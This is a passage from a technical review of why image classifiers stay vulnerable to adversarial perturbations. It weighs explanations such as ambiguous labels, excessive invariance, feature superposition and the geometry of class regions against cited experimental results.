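*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distances between real images. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212 of the brightness range (54/255) at the pixel value where they differ most. For the closest test and training images from different classes, that difference is 0.220. Two images conflict at a budget of 8/255 only if they differ by at most 16/255 at every pixel value, so even these pairs are more than three times too far apart to conflict.

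Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly robust classifier exists for any classes separated in this way. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible member. An attack moves an image by at most one budget, so the image stays within one budget of its own class and more than one budget away from every other class.

The proof assumes access to every possible member of each class, not just a sample, so it doesn't show how to train such a network. New photographs could also lie closer together than the ones in the dataset. And ℓ∞ distance can overstate how different two pictures are, since nearly identical pictures count as far apart if one pixel value differs greatly.

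*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives a general method for calculating the lowest robust error that any classifier could have on a given dataset. The method starts by finding sets of differently labelled images that an attacker could turn into the same picture. By Yang and colleagues' distances, CIFAR-10's training images contain no such sets at 8/255, so overlap in this strict sense can't explain why networks fail on the benchmark.

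Ambiguous photographs still seem to matter. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used a set of CIFAR-10 labels from many people to score each image:

label uncertainty = 1 − (share who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label)

An image officially labeled "cat" that 60% of people call a cat and 40% call a dog has a label uncertainty of 0.8. The images that leading networks misclassify have much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen ones. Zhang and Evans used this finding to estimate a limit on robust accuracy, which was well below earlier estimates that ignored labels. This limit applies only to classifiers that make a certain share of their errors on uncertain images, so a better classifier could exceed it.

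### When a network ignores a real change

If an attack really turns a 3 into a 5, a network that still classifies it as a 3 is wrong, but the benchmark counts that answer as correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of error excessive invariance and shows that training for robustness can cause it.

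They worked with MNIST digits because networks can resist large changes to them. Their automated attack found the training image of another class that was closest to the original digit after small rotations and shifts, then made the digit as similar to that image as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand for each type of budget. Forty people then classified both altered and unaltered digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

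| Largest change per pixel (ℓ∞) | Automated attack | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network provably gives the original label for at least 87% of the test set after any change of up to 0.4. On the hand-altered digits, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it covered only the original labels, and the alterations had often made those labels wrong.

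Networks with standard training did better on this test. Among the digits that people relabelled after automated changes of up to 0.3, a standard-trained network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Networks trained with larger budgets generally did worse, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 missed the new label more often than networks with standard training.

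Tramèr and colleagues attribute the error to overly robust features, the opposite of Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust ones. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to predict an "8" in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, but it isn't what makes a digit an 8. MNIST contains only neat, centred digits, so a network can rely on such a feature without losing accuracy. Training on digits with small rotations and shifts made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

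This weakens the idea that networks can't do better than humans. On a benchmark with fixed labels, a network can outscore people by ignoring changes that people notice. Yang and colleagues' result suggests that perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be possible in principle, but to reach it a network might have to label a picture "horse" even after an attack has made it look like a dog.

Bartoldson and colleagues applied the ten-step attack used in adversarial training to a test image of a horse, and the result looks like either a horse or a dog. If the attack also makes training images ambiguous, adversarial training may already teach the network to keep giving them their original labels.

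### Small changes that alter what people see

The MNIST budgets are roughly ten to thirteen times the usual 8/255, so results at those budgets reveal little about how often a standard attack changes a photograph's meaning. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered ImageNet photographs using PGD attacks on ResNet-50 networks with different kinds of training. They showed each picture for a fifth of a second to people recruited online, 119 in all, who chose among nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

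Attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 30, made against a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, stopped people from giving the original category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. Attacks on a standard-trained network had no such targeted effect, and random noise of the same ℓ2 norm doesn't normally affect recognition. A budget of 30 is well below the typical ℓ2 distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs, which is about 130.

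These results support Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that attacks on robust networks can change what a picture shows. Feng, Linsley and colleagues add further evidence in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, where they found that as ImageNet networks have become more accurate, the smallest changes that fool them have moved away from the features people use. Adversarial training moves these changes back toward those features.

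But a budget of 30 is ten times the budget used to train the network in Gaziv and colleagues' study. Targeted attacks needed a budget of about 9 to have a 10% effect on people's choices. Changes also typically had to be about twice as large to mislead people as often as they misled a second robust network of the same type.

The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is even smaller. A picture in this study has 150,528 pixel values, and changing every one by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 length of only about 6.1. Attacks within that budget should therefore rarely make people see a chosen animal. But the 1,000 ImageNet classes include many similar breeds, so a small change might still blur finer distinctions that Gaziv and colleagues didn't test.

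### How much of today's attack success this explains

The best estimate is for Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which misclassified 2,629 images under attack. It had already misclassified 632 of them without the attack. The attack caused the other 1,997 errors, a success rate of 21.3% among the 9,368 clean images the network had classified correctly.

If all 727 invalid images were among those 1,997, they would account for 36% of the attack's successes, and the other 1,270 would still give a success rate of 13.6%. If they were spread evenly over all 2,629 errors, they would account for 28% of the successes and leave a rate of about 15.4%. So roughly two-thirds or more of the attack's successes come from pictures that people can still recognise, at least by the study's rule.

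The true remainder may be larger, because PGD keeps altering a photograph after the network has changed its answer, up to the full budget. Where this produced an invalid picture, a smaller change to the same photograph might have fooled the network while leaving the original animal visible. Researchers could check this by attacking the 727 photographs again with gradually increasing budgets and showing people the first version of each that fools the network.

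On ImageNet, real changes to the picture probably explain less, since the budget is too small to shift people's answers much.

Attacks that change what a picture shows are not evidence for or against non-robust features. Non-robust features are meant to explain why networks make mistakes, and a network that answers "dog" is correct if the attack has made the picture show a dog. A classifier that used exactly the features people use would also change its answer. If the picture no longer shows anything clear, it has no correct label, so the network's answer is not a mistake.

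Attacked pictures that really look like another class can make the non-robust features account seem stronger than it is, unless researchers remove them first. The attack has altered a predictive pattern within the budget, so the formal definition may count that pattern as a non-robust feature. Crawford and colleagues' score has the same problem. If an attacked cat really looks like a dog, the four comparison networks should all move towards "dog", and the attack will score high. Some of the 63% of successful attacks that noticeably affected other networks may have changed the pictures in this way.

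## Does the way networks store features explain the attacks better?

Most attacks that still fool the best CIFAR-10 network produce pictures that people can recognise, so ambiguous pictures explain only part of the remaining attack success. Two newer proposed explanations for the rest concern the network itself. One is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The other is the enormous range of images that a network confidently assigns to each class.

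### Three features in two dimensions

Each number in a network's representation of an image is one dimension. The network stores a feature as a direction, and a stronger feature moves the representation further that way. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give an arrangement of this kind:

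v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (0.71, −0.71)

Suppose each feature measures the evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network multiplies each feature's direction by its evidence, adds the results to get a point h, and scores each class by how far h lies along that class's direction. An input with evidence 0.5, 0.8 and 0 for classes 1, 2 and 3 belongs to class 2. The network computes h = (0.5, 0.8) and scores of 0.5, 0.8 and −0.21, so it correctly picks class 2.

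Now an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 to 0.3. This moves h by (0.21, −0.21), so the score for class 1 rises to 0.71 and the score for class 2 falls to 0.59. The network outputs class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence. Changing feature 3 has also changed the other two scores, an effect called interference. Interference causes little trouble on ordinary inputs, because most features are absent from any given input.

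The most efficient attack changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with the difference between two directions:

δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (v_target − v_correct)

In this example the proportions are 1, −1 and 1.41, so the largest change is to the feature that belongs to neither class. An attack with an ℓ2 length of just over 0.15 is enough to change the answer. If each feature had its own dimension, the attacker would need a length of 0.21, at which point class 1 would have as much evidence as class 2 and the new answer would no longer be a mistake.

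How the features are arranged matters, as well as how many share the space. If v₃ were (0.71, 0.71), raising feature 3 would raise the scores for classes 1 and 2 equally and could not change their order. Stevinson and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish their account from the one in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which argues that compressing a network concentrates its sensitivity in a few directions, which attacks then exploit. Both arrangements compress three features into the same two dimensions, but they require different attacks.

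### Toy networks and a proxy for real ones

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and proposed that the two were linked. Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended the experiment in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Elimadi later adopted their toy network, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network doesn't sort inputs into classes, so an attack succeeds to the extent that it increases the reconstruction error.

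Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature is absent. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so the network can store more of them. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where networks stored features in opposite pairs.

Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis compared two networks in detail and found that average interference was about twice as high in the non-robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some patterns of overlap are easier to attack than others.

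Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so their overlaps can't be counted. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time, chosen from a large dictionary. They applied it to ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet with ℓ2 training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active features, it rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But the activity of robust networks may vary along fewer directions, which would also make it easier to rebuild, however much the features overlap.

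PGD also raised the average number of active features in the last stage of a ResNet-18 from 126 to 351. Interference would cause this increase, but so might any strong attack that adds features of a second class to an image. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes in real networks, because they can't change it directly there.

### Giving each class its own dimension

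Stevinson and colleagues trained classifiers on an evidence task like the one above. They could recompute the correct class after any change, so they counted an attack as a success only if the network's prediction changed and the correct class did not. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The table shows robust accuracy as the number of classes rose above the number of dimensions.

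| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Crowding seems to cause most of the drop along each row, although the number of classes also rises and might make the task harder by itself. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave only 11.1%.

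The zero in 1,000 is less impressive than it sounds, because a network with a dimension for every class can copy the evidence, so its answer changes only when the correct class does. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, adds that this control changes the number of dimensions relative to the number of classes. The control tests the mechanism, but it can't show how a network of fixed width would behave if its many features did not overlap.

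For real images, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of standard-trained vision transformers. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at 2/255, with attack success measured among images the models initially classified correctly. The last column gives the correlation between an attack's side effects on the eight classes other than the source and target and the side effects that the overlaps predict.

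| Dimensions for ten classes | No attack | Under attack | Attack success | Match with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 80% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 84% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 85% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 85% | 0.16 |

With two dimensions, interference clearly shapes the attacks. One attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. But when every class had its own dimension, attacks succeeded slightly more often, so crowding among the classes in the last layer can't be the main reason these networks are vulnerable. Superposition could still matter in earlier layers, which may hold far more features than there are classes. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

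### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a count of "effective features". They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer, took each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity, and calculated

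F = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ )

F is 4 for a layer with four equally active features and close to 1 for a layer dominated by one feature. The level of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

Adversarial training reduced F by up to 60% on ten-class tasks but increased it by up to 100% on two-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the deep layers grew up to fourfold. In a version a quarter as wide, the deep layers no longer gained features. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks become robust by adding features when they have spare capacity and by dropping features when they don't.

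Gorton and Lewis found signs of less superposition in the same network design. Their networks had to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which probably left less spare capacity, so the two results may be compatible. The two measures also differ, since one counts features and the other tracks how hard the activity is to reconstruct. But if robustness can improve while the number of features per neuron grows, that number can't be what makes a network vulnerable. A better version of the account would focus on which features overlap and whether an attacker can exploit the overlap.

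### A rival or a completion?

Ilyas and colleagues trace fragility to patterns in the data. In Stevinson and colleagues' account, the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class. The two accounts differ in the numerical example, where feature 3 is not evidence for class 1. An attack that changes only feature 3 therefore uses no pattern that predicts the target, and in that respect it resembles one of Nakkiran's adversarial bugs.

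Unlike his bugs, it may transfer. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random seeds and varied which features tended to occur together. When features occurred independently, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data made the networks arrange features in nearly the same way, 98% did. Transfer therefore doesn't prove that an attack uses a predictive pattern, which weakens Crawford and colleagues' method of sorting attacks by their effect on other networks.

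The mislabelled-image experiment is harder to explain by interference, because a new network learned from the attacks alone how to classify real images. Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks contain combinations of features that are useful. The example partly supports this, because the most efficient attack also raises the evidence for the target class and lowers the evidence for the correct one. These two changes make up half of the attack's squared length, and a new network could learn from them. But the more an attack relies on interference, the less a new network should be able to learn from it.

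Elimadi combines the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. The main evidence is the toy network that dropped exactly the 70 features built to be non-robust, whose maximum strength was 0.2, against 6 for the others. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, which is about 1 or slightly more. This nearly settled the result in advance, because the attacker could change a weak feature by about five times its maximum strength but a strong one by only about a fifth of its maximum.

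A fairer test would spread the features' strengths evenly above and below the attack's budget and weight the errors so that every feature counts equally. If the network then dropped the features that the attack could erase and kept the rest, their fragility would be the likely reason.

In another of Elimadi's experiments, all 100 features were equally strong and none was designed to be fragile. Adversarial training still made the network drop more of them than standard training did, so something else must have determined which ones it dropped. Elimadi reports that the dropped features interfered more with the others. But a dropped feature's direction has almost no length, so its measured interference is not very meaningful.

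Superposition therefore seems to complete the feature account rather than replace it. Like the dense mixtures in the feature purification account, it could explain why a network reacts to a faint pattern more strongly than the pattern warrants, but it doesn't explain why such patterns predict the labels of real photographs.

### How large a region each class occupies

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, starts from the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this region, the researchers start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in:

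dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one direction. If two directions have equal variance and the others have none, the result is (1 + 1)² / (1 + 1) = 2.

In a standard-trained CIFAR-10 network, the region of images assigned to each class has about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of a class vary in only about 10. Nearly all images sampled from these regions look like noise to a person. CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, has equally large regions, and its region for a meaningless string of letters is as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

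The proposed link to attacks is distance. If the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, any dog picture must lie close to it. The researchers modelled the region as a flat ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. For a random point, the average squared distance to the ellipsoid includes the term

(D − d) / 6

With D = 3,072, this term is 2 for a region of 3,060 dimensions and about 470 for one of 250, which correspond to distances of 1.4 and 22. An attack that changes every pixel value by 8/255 has a length of about 1.7, so it could reach the first region but not the second.

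The researchers then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions, and random images lay further from those regions. In the most robust networks, the regions still had about 250 dimensions per class, many times as many as photographs have. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the regions for deer, dog and horse had only 80 to 140 dimensions, and some images sampled from them showed recognisable animals. Several ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

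This evidence is correlational. None of the networks was trained to have smaller regions, and adversarial training could shrink the regions and stop attacks through separate mechanisms. The relationship is also loose. A network with 43% robust accuracy still had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions per class, so a network can be fairly robust even when its regions fill much of image space.

Some of the correlation may come from the method. Robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard networks. A fixed threshold of 90% therefore selects a much more extreme set of images for a robust network. The search also starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. If a standard network becomes confident after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure noise and will have a high measured dimension. Dimension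 and distance then both partly measure how far the search had to go.

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) found the opposite trend in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, an earlier study that shares two of the three researchers. They took random flat slices through image space and recorded how many dimensions a slice needed to meet a class's region. Networks with higher-dimensional regions were more accurate and more robust to random noise and other corruptions. These corruptions aren't adversarial attacks, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but shrinking the regions evidently doesn't improve a network in every respect.

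The distance argument also fits the remaining attacks poorly. For the lowest-dimensional regions, the measured squared distance was about 600. That is a distance of about 24, roughly fourteen times the length of an attack at 8/255. The search may have missed nearer points, and distances from real photographs were only slightly smaller. On these figures the most robust networks should be almost immune, yet attacks still succeed on about a fifth of the images they classify correctly. An attack succeeds once it pushes a cat photograph just past the boundary, even if the network is much less than 90% sure of "dog", and the size of the confident region is a poor guide to how close that boundary is.

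### Telling the accounts apart

The three accounts predict different things about the attacks that survive adversarial training. If non-robust features are responsible, attacks should succeed wherever the data contain predictive patterns that a perturbation within the budget can reverse, and a wider network should not help much. If superposition is responsible, attack success should fall when a network gets more dimensions for the same features. If the geometric account is right, attack success should fall whenever any method shrinks the class regions.

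Existing results are some evidence against the idea that attacks succeed simply because networks have too few dimensions for their features. In Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law, network size accounts for less than a tenth of their best network's predicted loss, so a far larger network would do only slightly better. But Stevinson and colleagues point out that larger networks may store more features instead of spacing out the ones they have.

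A cleaner test would use artificial images with planted patterns and separately vary whether the attack can reverse any of the patterns and whether the network has a dimension for each one. The most informative case is a network with fewer dimensions than patterns, where every pattern is too strong to reverse. The feature account predicts that attacks on this network will mostly fail after adversarial training, while the superposition account predicts that many will still succeed. The predictions are swapped when the attack can reverse the patterns and the network has a dimension for each one.

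Researchers could test the geometric account by training some of the networks to be unsure about noise. This should shrink the class regions without attacking the training images. If attacks still succeeded as often, the dimension of the regions would be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause.

Researchers could also run a quicker check on existing networks. If dimension governs vulnerability, the classes with the smallest regions should be the hardest to push other images into. Li and Li's results are an early hint that they aren't. "Dog" had one of the smallest regions in the 71% network, but in Li and Li's own adversarially trained network, attacks turned cats into dogs far more often than cars into planes. The networks differ, and some of those cats may have been misclassified before the attack. Still, the resemblance between two classes seems to matter more than the size of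 the target class's region.
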